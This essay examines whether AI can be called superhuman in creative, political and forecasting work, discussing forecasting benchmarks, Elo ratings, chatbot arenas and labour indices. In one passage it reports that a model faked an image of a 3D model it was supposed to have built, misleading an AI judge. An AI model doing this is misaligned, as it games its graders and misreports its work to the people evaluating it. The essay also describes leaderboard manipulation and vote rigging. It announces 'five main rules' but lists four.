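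Chang's argument has two main steps, and the first is to show that "equally good" is often wrong. Suppose a cup of coffee tastes neither better nor worse to you than a cup of tea. If they were equally good, a slightly more fragrant cup of the same tea would have to be better than the coffee, but you may find that it isn't. You can hardly be mistaken about which drink tastes better to you, so Chang thinks ignorance alone doesn't explain this.

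The other step is to show that such things can still be comparable. Imagine a series of sculptors that begins with Michelangelo, each slightly worse than the one before in a single respect, and ends with Talentlessi, who is terrible. Mozart is clearly more creative than Talentlessi, so those two are comparable. Chang finds it hard to believe that one such small change could make a comparable pair incomparable. If it can't, we can work back up the series and conclude that Mozart is comparable with Michelangelo too.

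Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, objects that this argument resembles a well-known fallacy, which concludes that someone with a million pounds is not rich because someone with £1 is not rich and an extra pound never makes a person rich. The reasoning fails because "rich" has a vague boundary, and "comparable with Mozart" may have one too. If its boundary is sharp, Chang's claim about small changes just contradicts the opposing view, and the series of sculptors adds nothing to the argument. Elson does not claim to have shown that parity is impossible.

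He also describes a simpler account of such cases, which does not require a fourth relation. Perhaps Mozart is more creative on some acceptable weightings and Michelangelo on others, so it is indeterminate which is more creative. The same is true of the earlier example, in which the AI has 9 and 6 and the human has 7 and 8.

On either account, a system could keep improving for years without becoming superhuman on any particular date. If the AI raises its craft score from 6 to 7, it beats the human who scores 7 for originality and 8 for craft whenever originality gets more than a third of the weight, where before it needed more than half. If it raises its craft score to 8, it wins on any weighting that gives originality some weight. Forecasters who want a date would have to choose which point along the way counts as superhuman.

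### Gaining power and governing well

*Import AI 451*, an issue of Jack Clark's newsletter on AI research, describes a proposal by the Stanford political economist Andy Hall for a "political superintelligence". Hall means AI tools that help citizens, representatives and institutions understand trade-offs, compete for power and act more effectively. These are different skills, and the sceptical argument applies to them differently.

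Gaining power takes many abilities, such as raising money, making speeches and forming alliances, but an election has a win condition, so nobody has to decide how much each ability counts. The second premise is therefore false here, and the obstacle to measurement is that there are few elections.

Governing can be judged by more than one measure. Suppose one policy raises average income by 10% and leaves poverty unchanged, while another halves poverty and leaves average income unchanged. Two economists could agree on these figures and still disagree about which policy is better. Gallie finds two ideas of social justice in ordinary use, one based on rewarding merit and the other on providing a decent life for everyone who cooperates. Each economist may hold a different one.

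More qualified judges would not help much. Hume thought readers could make allowances for old customs, as they do for the ruffs in their ancestors' portraits, but not for cruelty that a poet describes without disapproval. People who are confident of their moral standards will not give them up to please a writer, as Hume wrote, and they are even less likely to do so for a government.

A policy that raises incomes more than its rival, reduces poverty more and does no worse in any other respect is still better on both ideas of justice. An AI adviser could also take its aims from whoever is in office. If it found better ways to achieve socialist aims than the best socialist advisers could, and did the same for conservatives and greens, it would be superhuman at policy advice, and no one would have to decide which party was right.

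This has a limit, because some political aims concern who makes the decisions. Gallie describes one view of democracy in which citizens should take part continuously in political life at every level. People who hold this view may count government by a brilliant machine as a loss, even if it raises incomes.

### Which versions of the argument survive

"Superhuman" can have a meaning in art and politics even without a complete ranking of performances, because a system that leads on everything competent people care about is better overall. But when a system leads in some respects and trails in others, there is often no fact about whether it is better overall until somebody states how much each respect counts. This applies to most claims that a system is slightly better than the best human artists.

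If people have moral disagreements about what government is for, no test of skill can show that a machine governs better than any human, although a test could show that it is better at reaching a given goal. Critics who value a work partly because a human made it can also deny that a machine will ever be the greatest novelist, however good its novels are.

All these doubts, except the one about human authorship, are less serious for large leads than for small ones. Mozart is clearly more creative than Talentlessi, even though one composed and the other sculpted. A machine as far above Mozart as Mozart is above Talentlessi would be just as easy to rank, if music leaves that much room for improvement.

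## How much room there is above the best humans

Headroom is the gap between the best human performance and the best possible performance. It limits how far a machine can surpass people, so on a task with little headroom, "superhuman" can't mean much more than "slightly better".

In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, an essay for the research group AI Impacts, Heninger and Johnson (2023) point out that there can be little room above the best humans for two opposite reasons. A task may be so easy that people already do it almost perfectly. Two careful adults always draw at noughts and crosses, and a superintelligence could do no better against either of them. Or a task may be so unpredictable that nobody can do it well. Picking next week's lottery numbers is an extreme case, since a genius and a child have the same chance.

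Headroom is usually hard to measure, because nobody knows what the best possible performance looks like, and human results alone can mislead. Stockfish is far above the top human chess players, even though their almost equal ratings might suggest that they are close to a limit. When a machine overtakes people, its lead shows the minimum amount of room there was above them. Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, a 2026 post by the writer Scott Alexander, measures the room in chess by handicaps. When computers first overtook the human champion, a handicap of one pawn was enough to put the human back in front. The handicap needed is now about 2.4 pawns, and it is too early to say whether it is levelling off.

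### Chaos and the limits of prediction

Heninger and Johnson focus on unpredictable tasks. They start from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace's 1814 claim that an intelligence would be certain of the whole future if it knew every force in nature and the position of every object at one instant, and could analyse all of it. They reply that many systems are chaotic, meaning that any uncertainty about their present state grows exponentially. No measurement is perfectly precise, so even a flawless calculator would eventually fail to predict such a system.

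Weather is the standard example of a limit on prediction. Simulations of the atmosphere are fairly accurate for a few days, but after about 10 days they do worse than a guess based on the historical climate of the place.

Suppose the error in a forecast doubles every *d* days. An initial error of *e* grows to *e* × 2<sup>*t*/*d*</sup> after *t* days. If the forecast becomes useless once the error reaches some size *E*, it lasts for

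*T* = *d* × log<sub>2</sub>(*E*/*e*) days.

Better measurement makes *e* smaller, but *T* grows only with the logarithm of the improvement. If the error doubles every 1.5 days, measuring the atmosphere a thousand times more precisely means the error needs about ten more doublings to reach the same size, since 2<sup>10</sup> is 1,024. The forecast therefore lasts 10 × 1.5 = 15 days longer. Another thousandfold improvement adds only another 15 days. Stretching a 10-day forecast to 100 days would take 60 extra doublings, which requires measurements more than a billion billion times as precise. Physics rules that out, because Heisenberg's uncertainty principle guarantees some uncertainty at the scale of atoms, and chaos can amplify it.

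Some things about a chaotic system remain predictable. We can't forecast whether it will rain in London on a particular day next January, but we can predict that the month's average temperature will be lower than July's. Heninger and Johnson accept that a superintelligence might predict such averages better than humans can, and might find patterns that humans have missed. They add that in some chaotic systems the averages also change unpredictably.

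People may be partly chaotic. Individual neurons and small networks of neurons can behave either chaotically or non-chaotically, and nobody has settled which description fits the brain as a whole. If some human behaviour is inherently unpredictable, a superintelligence would find it harder to gain precise, long-term control over a person.

This is a good argument against plans that depend on a long chain of exact responses, such as a two-year scheme to start a war through private conversations. It has less force against ordinary persuasion. A persuader hears each reply before choosing the next sentence, much as a weather forecaster starts again each morning with new measurements. Campaigns also work on averages, so they need to know that a message wins over 3% of undecided voters, but not which ones.

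### The case for low ceilings in politics and persuasion

Most sceptics about superhuman politicians and persuaders base their case more on the record of human experts than on physics. A chess player finds out within hours whether a plan worked, but a politician may wait years for a result that also depends on circumstances. Practice does little for people who don't know which of their choices helped. Developers who want to train an AI system to persuade similarly lack an easy, reliable way to score each reply's persuasiveness. Listeners also resist persuasion and can walk away.

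The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected political experts' forecasts for about two decades. The average expert did little better than chance, and worse than simple statistical rules. Tetlock's later forecasting tournaments identified "superforecasters", people who are consistently more accurate than others, so the skill exists. But their advantage holds only over fairly short periods.

The economist Bryan Caplan has said that not even the most incredible intelligence in the universe could "construct 10 words that will make me kill myself". This is hard to dispute, but Caplan chose a very short message and an act that almost everyone resists. A chess engine that starts without most of its pieces will also lose, and we learn little from the loss about how well it plays with all of them. No human could persuade Caplan in ten words either, so a machine that failed might still be superhuman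 at persuasion.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor turned the low-ceiling view into a prediction in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They accept that machines are far ahead of people at chess. But they think such leads occur only in simple games with few sources of error, according to *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from the AI Futures Project, which expects much faster progress. In a passage quoted by a reader on their newsletter, AI Snake Oil, they predict that AI will not "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. They are especially confident when the humans work in teams with simple automated tools. They also predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at persuading people to act against their own self-interest.

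### Replies to the low-ceiling case

One argument that there is room above the best humans is that humans differ greatly from one another. The AI Futures Project observes that some people need orders of magnitude less data than others to learn something, and sees no reason why the limit should lie at the human level. Similarly, the best preachers and salespeople seem to be much more persuasive than average ones, which they couldn't be if the ceiling were just above ordinary ability. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because a famous politician may have risen to power through luck and timing, and a top salesperson may mainly be good at finding people who already want to buy.

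Differences between listeners may matter more. Suppose ten cult leaders can each win over a different 3% of the population. A system that could tell which leader's manner would suit each listener, and imitate it, would win over 30% without any technique that humans lack. The true gain would be smaller, since some people are probably susceptible to several leaders. It would also depend on whether listeners respond to a machine as they would to a person.

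Allowing deception, bribery and threats would also raise the ceiling, because a system with money or stolen secrets would have many more ways to succeed. But this doesn't always count against Narayanan and Kapoor. Bribes and threats work by changing what is in a person's interest, so an official who leaks a document for a million dollars, or to stop a blackmailer, may be acting rationally. A fraud victim, by contrast, acts against their own interest while believing they are serving it. Human fraudsters achieve this every day, and the open question is whether a machine could do it much better.

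Another reply is that small advantages add up. Suppose one side wins 55% of its encounters with an equally funded rival, so that each encounter is still mostly luck. It will win most of a series of 101 encounters about 84% of the time, and most of a series of 1,001 about 99.9% of the time. So even if skill can improve the odds of each encounter only slightly, the better side can be nearly certain to win overall. The calculation assumes that the encounters are independent, which is often false in politics. An economic crash affects every constituency at once, so a party with a slight advantage in all of them can still lose most.

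### AI against the best human forecasters

The forecasting half of Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction is easier to test than the persuasion half, because forecasts can be checked against events. AI systems have outdone expert persuaders at changing people's views in experiments, but changing someone's view of a policy is different from getting them to act against their own interest.

Researchers often grade forecasts with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% earns 0.25. If the chance of an event is *p*, as far as anyone could possibly know, a forecaster who answers *f* can expect a score of

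*p*(1 − *p*) + (*f* − *p*)<sup>2</sup>.

If an event has a 70% chance of happening, a forecaster who answers 60% has an expected squared error of 0.21 + 0.01 = 0.22. The 0.21 comes from the uncertainty of the event, so skill can reduce only the 0.01. The best possible forecaster can expect 0.21, a difference so small that it may take hundreds of questions to tell the two apart.

The best-known comparison is ForecastBench, a test that the Forecasting Research Institute runs on events that have not happened yet, so no system can have seen the answers in training. The institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported a Brier score of 0.101 for GPT-4.5, the best model at the time, which was worse than the superforecasters' 0.081. The institute's later post, *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, extrapolated the trend and estimated that AI would match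 superforecasters in November 2026.

AI probably caught up sooner. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, from July 2026, could not statistically distinguish several AI systems from superforecasters. The top system, from the company Cassi AI, breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines forecasts from several models. The institute considered the results more consistent with parity than with an AI lead.

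Half of the questions in ForecastBench come from databases of figures such as share prices, which suits machines. The others come from prediction platforms, where people forecast or bet on events, and more often call for judgment about something new. The institute scores both on a scale where, as Epoch AI explains, 50 is an uninformed guess and 100 is perfect. On the platform questions, superforecasters still led the nearest AI system by 80.3 to 75.8 in April 2026, according to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*. By August, Cassi's system led the superforecasters by 76.6 to 75.6.

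The superforecasters' forecasts all dated from July 2024, so the fall in their score does not mean that they had become worse. In *The Copier Line*, a reanalysis of the data, Dominus (2026) attributes the fall to a harder pool of questions, which shifted the scale. Only 57 of the platform questions they answered have been resolved.

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' work, thinks this comparison is unfair. In *Not So Fast*, it objects that the superforecasters worked largely alone and made few updates, whereas they normally discuss questions in teams and revise their answers. The company has a commercial interest in the result, but its point about teams matters here because Narayanan and Kapoor specifically mention them.

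Everyone in the comparison also saw the platform's own price or probability for each question from ten days before forecasts were due. Dominus calculates that a forecaster who submitted that number would score 70.93. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than that. None did demonstrably better after a correction for the number of entries, since a few out of 527 will do well by luck. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest, scoring about five points above 70.93. That could mean that little room remains above a good market, or that the questions were mostly easy, since half of them had market prices within five percentage points of 0% or 100%.

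Metaculus, a forecasting platform, runs a more direct contest in which bots and its professional forecasters answer the same questions in the same season. It combines the forecasts of ten professionals and, separately, those of the ten best bots. A score of zero means the teams tied, and a negative score means the professionals won. The bots scored −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025 and −1.25 in spring 2026. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a score of −0.26 for the summer 2026 season. If the teams were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 93% of the time.

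Individual results still favour the best humans slightly. In spring, nine of the ten professionals finished above every bot, and in summer four did. Luck affects individual rankings more than team scores, but on this evidence the best single forecaster is still a person. That person may well have used AI. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) writes that top human forecasters already use it to find information and supplement their analysis. De Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, wrote a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best humans, but now thinks they are close.

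Narayanan and Kapoor's forecasting prediction still holds as of December 2026, but only just, because AI systems have caught up with trained humans without clearly passing them. The tests mix elections with share prices and sports, so a system could do better or worse on elections than its overall score suggests. If humans are already close to the best possible accuracy, AI scores should now level off near human scores; otherwise they should keep rising past that level. The change between the spring and summer seasons is too small to show which is happening.

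### How much better forecasting could get

In his post, Alexander tries to estimate how much room is left. He begins with an argument for a low ceiling from Daniel Reeves, who co-wrote a 2010 study of forecasts about sport and film revenues. Prediction markets beat simple statistical models by only 3% for sport and 6% for films, perhaps because the models had already captured most of what anyone could know.

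Alexander replies that sport is a misleading example, because leagues use salary caps and player drafts to keep teams evenly matched. In the sports data, the markets' Brier score was 0.04 better than answering 50% every time. On Metaculus, where many questions concern geopolitics, the professionals' score is 0.13 better than the same guess. Human forecasters there have already removed about three times as much uncertainty as the sports figures suggest is possible.

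Astral Codex Ten then makes three rough estimates of the ceiling, on a scale where professional forecasters score 35, the best human team scores 40 to 50 and perfect foresight scores 100:

- If the best possible AI improves on humans by as much as markets improved on simple models, it reaches 56.
- If it improves on the best human team by as much as that team improved on ordinary superforecasters, it reaches 65.
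- If human forecasters are as far from perfect as human chess players, who are about three pawns short, it reaches 85.

To show what these scores mean, Alexander imagines a market that gives a 50% chance to an event that will happen. On average, the three AIs would put the chance at 54%, 56% and 62%. Alexander puts the chance that AI will go far beyond the top humans at about 70%. But the estimates rest on analogies with other fields, and the chess one in particular assumes that two very different activities have similar limits.

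Most people would not notice the difference between a 50% forecast and a 54% one, but someone who bets on thousands of events would, because the gains compound. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, an earlier post by Alexander (2026), describes a startup founder whose AI had turned $35 into $2 million, nearly 16 doublings, in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market. This result doesn't show that the AI forecasts better than the best humans, because many of the people it bet against were probably amateurs.

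## Elo ratings and other pairwise comparisons

Judges can compare two speeches or drawings directly, although no later event will settle which is better, as it would for two forecasts. Researchers usually turn many such verdicts into ratings with a formula from chess.

### From results to ratings

Arpad Elo devised the chess system, which gives each player a single number. Boubdir, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Elo Uncovered*, describe how AI researchers apply it. If player A has the rating *R*<sub>a</sub> and player B has the rating *R*<sub>b</sub>, A's expected score against B is

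*E* = 1 / (1 + 10<sup>(*R*<sub>b</sub> − *R*<sub>a</sub>)/400</sup>).

A win counts as 1, a draw as a half and a loss as 0. If A leads by 200 rating points, *E* = 1/(1 + 10<sup>−0.5</sup>) = 0.76, so A can expect about 76% of the available points. For a lead of 846 rating points, the gap between Stockfish and Carlsen in late 2026, *E* is about 99%. Taken literally, this means Carlsen would score one point in about 130 games.

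After each game, A's rating changes by *K*(*S* − *E*), where *S* is the actual score and *K* sets the size of the change. Chess organisers typically use a *K* of 16 for experienced players and 32 for novices. With *K* = 16, a player expected to score 76% gains about 4 points for a win and loses about 12 for a defeat.

Statisticians know the same formula as the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each player a positive strength *s*, and A beats B with probability *s*<sub>a</sub>/(*s*<sub>a</sub> + *s*<sub>b</sub>). If we define *s* as 10<sup>*R*/400</sup>, this becomes Elo's formula, and each additional 400 rating points multiplies a player's strength by ten. Elo's method updates its estimates after each game, whereas statisticians usually fit a Bradley–Terry model to all the results at once.

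The formula uses only the differences between ratings, so adding 1,000 points to everyone's rating changes no prediction. The scale therefore has no natural zero, and it makes no sense to say that a player rated 3,650 is 30% better than one rated 2,804. Hamilton, Kalenkova and Roughan (2024), in *Elo Ratings in the Presense of Intransitivity*, proved that the results determine a unique set of ratings only if a chain of games connects all the players. Few games connect chess engines with humans, so the prediction that Carlsen would score one point in 130 games against an engine is only a rough guess.

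The same problem affects ratings of chatbots. To compare ratings from several public collections of votes, *JudgeArena* (Lushtaku, Kargi and colleagues, 2026) had to rely on the one model that appeared in all of them. Ratings from a pool that contains only AI systems can show which system is best, but not how any of them compares with humans. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) notes that many benchmarks also measure new systems against earlier ones rather than against people.

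### When results run in a circle

Suppose A beats B in 70% of their games, B beats C in 70% and C beats A in 70%. If every pair plays equally often, each player wins half their games overall, so all three get the same rating. The formula then predicts 50% for each pairing instead of 70%. No other ratings would fix this, because a 70% score corresponds to a lead of 147 points, so A would have to be 147 points above B, B 147 above C, and C 147 above A.

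Even the three-way tie depends on the schedule. If A and C never meet, their results against B put A 294 points above C. The formula then predicts that A would win 84% of games against C, when A would really win 30%. If A and B never meet, B gets the highest rating instead. Hamilton and colleagues proved that whenever the true chances of winning don't fit the formula exactly, at least two schedules lead to different final ratings. Whoever arranges the matches can therefore influence who comes first.

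*On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive* (Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel, 2023) proves that Elo ratings can put players in the wrong order even when no players beat each other in a circle. Suppose player 1 beats both player 2 and player 3 55% of the time, and player 2 beats player 3 95% of the time. If each pair plays 100 games, player 1 wins 110 games in total and player 2 wins 45 + 95 = 140. Player 2 gets the higher rating despite losing to player 1 55% of the time. So a system that is called superhuman because it has the highest rating may not beat every human.

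Bertrand and colleagues fix this by giving each player two numbers, one for strength and one for consistency. The stronger player is always the favourite, but more consistent players beat weaker opponents and lose to stronger ones more reliably. The researchers tested the method on 4.7 million online chess games and 1.7 million games of StarCraft II, a strategy game in which one style of play can beat a second, which beats a third, which beats the first. When they kept only pairs of chess players with more than 80 games against each other, the fitted model contained no such circles. A ranking fitted the StarCraft results less well, even for pairs with more than 200 games.

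Boubdir and colleagues found that when a program updates ratings after each game, the final numbers depend on the order of the games and on *K*. They simulated 1,000 comparisons between two language models and shuffled the order. The order hardly mattered when one model won at least 60% of the time. When the models were nearly equal, a single ordering could put the weaker one ahead, so they recommend averaging over at least 100 orderings. They saw the same pattern in human judgments of real models, where a 64–36 result gave stable ratings and a 51–49 result did not.

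They describe some of these errors as failures of transitivity, the property that if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C. But their simulations matched A with B and B with C, never A with C, so C had no chance to beat A. Some errors may also come from the small number of comparisons. With 1,000 comparisons, the standard error of a win rate near 50% is about 1.6 percentage points, so no formula could reliably distinguish a model that wins 51% of the time from one that wins 50%.

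Fitting the Bradley–Terry model to all the results at once keeps the order of the games from affecting the ratings, and having every pair meet equally often removes the bias from uneven schedules. But if A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, there is no best player for either method to identify.

### When votes replace rules

When people compare essays or pictures, their votes decide the winner, as the rules do in chess. Elo ratings are calculated the same way, but they measure how well the work does with the people who voted, whether passers-by or creative professionals. A system can raise its rating by producing better work or by learning what those voters like.

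Voting can also produce circles when every voter is consistent. Suppose one voter ranks three poems A, B, C, a second ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Each poem beats the next 67% of the time, much like the players above. Voters who give different weights to originality and craft could easily disagree in this way.

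Researchers often use language models as judges because they are cheaper than people, but these models can also prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. *ELSPR* (2025) reports a non-transitivity rate of 68% for the advanced model Qwen2.5-Max, and found that filtering another judge's training data reduced its rate from 64% to 50%. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) suggests that such cycles may come from a mixture of several coherent orderings, as with the three voters, rather than from random error. If so, collecting more verdicts won't eliminate them.

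Many automatic tests compare every system with one fixed baseline, which saves money but makes the ranking depend on the baseline. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) recommends comparing every pair of systems and then fitting a Bradley–Terry model, which it found produces more consistent rankings.

### How noisy judges limit a rating

Suppose that a system's work is always better than a rival's, and that a judge picks the better work with probability *q*. The system wins a share *q* of the comparisons, so in direct comparison its lead settles at

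400 × log<sub>10</sub>(*q*/(1 − *q*)).

If the judge is right 75% of the time, a system can lead its rival by at most 400 × log<sub>10</sub>(3), or about 191 points, even if its work is always better. A system whose work is better in only nine cases out of ten would win 0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 70% of comparisons and lead by 147 points. Because of the judge's mistakes, only 44 points separate the two systems. To show a lead as large as Stockfish's over Carlsen, judges would have to be right more than 99% of the time.

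A system's rating can exceed the limit if the pool contains intermediate rivals. Suppose A is always better than B, B is always better than C, and judges pick the better system 75% of the time in any pairing. If judges compare only neighbours, A leads B by 191 points and B leads C by 191, which puts A 382 points above C. But A would still win only 75% of direct comparisons with C, so if judges compare all three pairs equally often, A's lead over C falls to about 263 points. The size of the lead therefore depends partly on which pairs the testers chose to compare.

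The calculation assumes that judges make as many mistakes when the difference in quality is large as when it is small. In practice they probably make fewer, since almost anyone can tell a professional illustration from a child's drawing. The limit matters most when judges are hasty or inattentive, or when the work is so advanced that they can't see what makes it better.

Votes on chatbot answers are very noisy. Lushtaku and colleagues rejudged 200 comparisons and got a Cohen's kappa of 0.2 with the original voters, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. If we ignore draws and assume that each answer is equally likely to win, this means they agreed about 60% of the time. Two equally reliable judges who made independent mistakes would agree that often if each were right about 72% of the time, which would limit a lead to about 167 Elo points. But some of the disagreement is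 probably a matter of taste, with neither judge mistaken.

Adding judges raises the limit. If three judges are each right 75% of the time and decide by majority, the majority will be right 84% of the time, and a perfect system can lead by up to 293 points. This works only if their mistakes are independent. If all three prefer the longer answer, a majority vote won't correct that bias.

### Public chatbot arenas

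Chatbot Arena, also known as LMArena, is the best-known public source of such ratings. A user types a question, sees answers from two anonymous models and votes for one of them or declares a draw. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the site's operators switched from Elo's method to a Bradley–Terry model because it is more stable.

In a 2025 study, Wu and Aji found that a single Elo score gives too much weight to fluent style and too little to factual accuracy. They proposed separate ratings for different qualities. Whether a preference for style is a fault depends on the task, since style matters much more in a poem than in an answer about drug doses.

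Tang and colleagues studied draws, which make up 30–40% of the votes in three collections from the site. A rating system normally treats a draw as evidence that two models are about equally good, and moves their ratings closer together. But models with similar ratings did not draw noticeably more often than others. Draws depended more on the question, with very easy questions about 37% more likely to end in a draw and highly objective ones about 35% more likely. When the researchers stopped changing ratings after draws, most of the rating systems they tested predicted later votes slightly better. Two models can therefore look equal because users asked them questions that both could answer, just as a brilliant historian and a competent one would get similar ratings if everyone asked them when the Second World War ended.

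Companies can also exploit the process. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports that Chatbot Arena let a few favoured companies test several versions of a model privately and publish only the score they chose. Measured scores vary by chance, so the best of many is likely to be too high. In a simulation, testing ten versions raised the best score by about 100 points, which corresponds to winning 64% of comparisons instead of 50%. Tests on the real site confirmed that a company could gain from this even when its versions were identical or nearly so.

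Outsiders can interfere too. A dishonest voter who can recognise a model's answers could always vote for it, but each model appears in only about 1% of new comparisons. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025) describes a more efficient method. Because all the ratings are connected, votes on other models can also help the favoured one, for instance by lowering its closest rivals' ratings. In experiments based on about 1.7 million past votes, a few hundred rigged votes could improve a model's rank. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) describes a similar weakness, reported to the site in August 2024, and defences developed with the site's team.

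Even an arena with perfect security would have no human competitors. Its operators could add some by sending some questions to expert writers, but users would probably notice that some answers took an hour. To hide the difference, the operators would have to delay the models' answers too or collect the human answers in advance.

### Comparing AI work with a professional's

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) compares AI systems with human professionals, using work the professionals had already done. Its 240 projects, mostly from freelancers on Upwork, include animated videos, architectural plans and data analysis. The median project took 11.5 hours and cost $200. An AI system gets the same instructions and files as the professional did. Three evaluators then decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version as at least as good as the professional's.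 The automation rate is the percentage of projects that pass.

The evaluators also compare AI systems with one another and give each an Elo rating, on a scale where the human professionals are fixed at 1,000. In October 2025 the best system, Manus, had a rating of 509 and an automation rate of 2.5%. Under the Elo formula, a gap of 491 points corresponds to a success rate of nearly 6%, so the ratings only roughly matched the direct comparison with humans.

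Scores have risen quickly since then. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, a July 2026 update, gives 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, its page on the newer model, lists 41.3% for Fable 5.2, 21.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 20.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

Fable 5.2 scores 41.3%, so it still fails to match the professional on most projects. The score is hard to compare with human ability, because a second freelancer would also do worse than the first on some projects. If the two were equally good and never tied, the second would score only 50%. A system could also score 100% without being superhuman, by tying on every project. The freelancers were experienced, averaging 2,341 hours of work on Upwork, but they were not chosen as the best in the world. To support a claim that an AI is superhuman, evaluators would need to count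 only the projects on which its work was clearly better, and compare it with work by the leading people in each field.

The early failures also had little to do with taste. Evaluators found that 36% of the AI systems' submissions were incomplete and 18% contained corrupted files. Failures included videos that lasted eight seconds instead of eight minutes. Such failures are easy to recognize, which helps explain why judges agreed 94.4% of the time about whether work passed. They agreed only 56.9% of the time when they compared two AI systems' work and had the option of calling it equal. Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement about passing to fall as the work improves, so the verdicts may become less reliable just as AI systems approach the professionals' level.

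Replacing the human evaluators with an AI judge made the scores too high. The Center for AI Safety adjusted such a judge until it matched human verdicts on older systems, then tried it on newer ones. It passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, where humans passed 6.3%, and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, where humans passed 8.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake a picture of a bathroom it was supposed to have modelled in 3D, which a judge could notice only by opening the 3D file. The AI judge still ranked the systems in nearly the right order, so it would be useful for finding the best system, but not for deciding whether it had overtaken humans.

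The index leaves out several kinds of work that matter in politics and persuasion. Mazeika and colleagues excluded projects that involve talking to the client or working in a team, and projects whose results take time to appear, such as improving a website's position in search results. An advertisement can therefore pass because it looks professional, even if it wouldn't sell anything.

Other tests of office work show how much the scoring method matters. Anthropic lists two scores for each model on AA-Briefcase, a test of knowledge work. Opus 5.5 scored 61.2% and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon 61.8% on a rubric, which awards marks for specific requirements. Their Elo ratings were further apart, at 1,800 for Opus 5.5 and 1,611 for Gemini, which corresponds to Opus 5.5 winning about 75% of comparisons. Fable 5.2 had the best rubric score, 66.1%, but its Elo rating of 1,785 was slightly below that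 of Opus 5.5. Employers may apply a different standard again. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks that staff at the research group Epoch AI regularly do, and none met the standard the group expects of an employee.

### Games as substitutes for open domains

Another way to include humans is to invent a contest that has a winner and requires some of the same skills as politics or persuasion. Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players control the great powers of Europe before the First World War. They negotiate in private, then reveal their moves at the same time, and nothing forces them to keep their promises. In 2022 Meta's program Cicero played 40 games in an anonymous online league. It scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top 10% of players who had taken part more than once, which is a strong result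 but not a superhuman one.

Diplomacy has a win condition, and people can play it thousands of times. But its players all want control of the board, and everyone knows it, whereas politicians often have to find out what people want, or change it. A program might also win through excellent tactics and only adequate conversation, which testers could check by having it play some games without sending messages. Elo's formula would also fit badly, because it describes contests between two sides and Diplomacy has seven players. The other six can join forces against whoever seems strongest, so a reputation for being the best may be a handicap.

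Debate contests are closer to ordinary persuasion, but they have no independent win condition, because judges or an audience choose the winner. Some organisers poll the audience before and after the debate, and the side that gains more support wins. This can favour the side that starts with less support. If 80% of the audience agrees with a proposal beforehand, its supporters can gain at most 20 percentage points, while its opponents can gain 80. Debaters also speak to an audience that came to listen, so Tadepalli's objection to persuasion experiments applies to debates too. A poll taken straight after a debate also doesn't show whether people still hold their new opinion a month later.

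In social deduction games such as Werewolf, a few players secretly belong to a hostile team and must avoid discovery while the group discusses whom to eliminate. The rules decide who wins, and lying well is an important part of the game. But all the players know that somebody is lying, whereas fraud victims usually suspect nothing. Players also don't lose their savings or friends if they trust the wrong person. Deceiving people and detecting deception are separate skills, so a single rating could hide the fact that a system was superhuman at deceiving but poor at detecting. Testers would need to rate each role separately and change the teams often enough that good teammates didn't inflate a player's rating.

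A system could become superhuman at any of these games without being superhuman at politics or persuasion. The games would be better evidence if skill at them carried over to real tasks, for example if strong Diplomacy players negotiated better contracts than weak ones with similar experience. Even a strong link among humans might not hold for machines, because a program trained on millions of games can learn habits that work only within the rules.

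## Expert panels as a measure of creativity

An expert panel judges how good the results of an open-ended activity are, without replacing the activity with a rule-based game such as Diplomacy. Prize juries have long worked this way. Psychologists turned the idea into a measuring technique in the 1980s, and researchers now use similar panels to compare AI writing with human writing.

### Amabile's technique

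The psychologist Teresa Amabile set out the consensual assessment technique in a 1982 paper. She wanted to study how people's circumstances affect their creativity, but most existing tests treated creativity as a lasting trait, much as an IQ test treats intelligence (Hennessey, Amabile and Mueller, *Consensual Assessment*, 2011). The scoring was supposedly objective but often reflected the test designer's own idea of what is creative. Amabile instead gave people something to make, such as a collage that "makes them feel silly", and asked judges to rate the results.

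Her theoretical definition of a creative product is a novel and appropriate response to an open-ended task. That definition doesn't specify how to measure novelty, so for experiments she adopted a second one, quoted in *A scattered CAT* (Cseh and Jeffries, 2019), under which a product is "creative to the extent that appropriate observers independently agree it is creative". These observers, or judges, must know the field. They receive no definition of creativity, and each applies their own.

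The technique has five main rules:

- The judges all have some experience of the field, and roughly the same amount.
- They work alone, without training or discussion.
- They rate the works relative to one another, not against the greatest works in the field.
- Each judge sees the works in a different random order.
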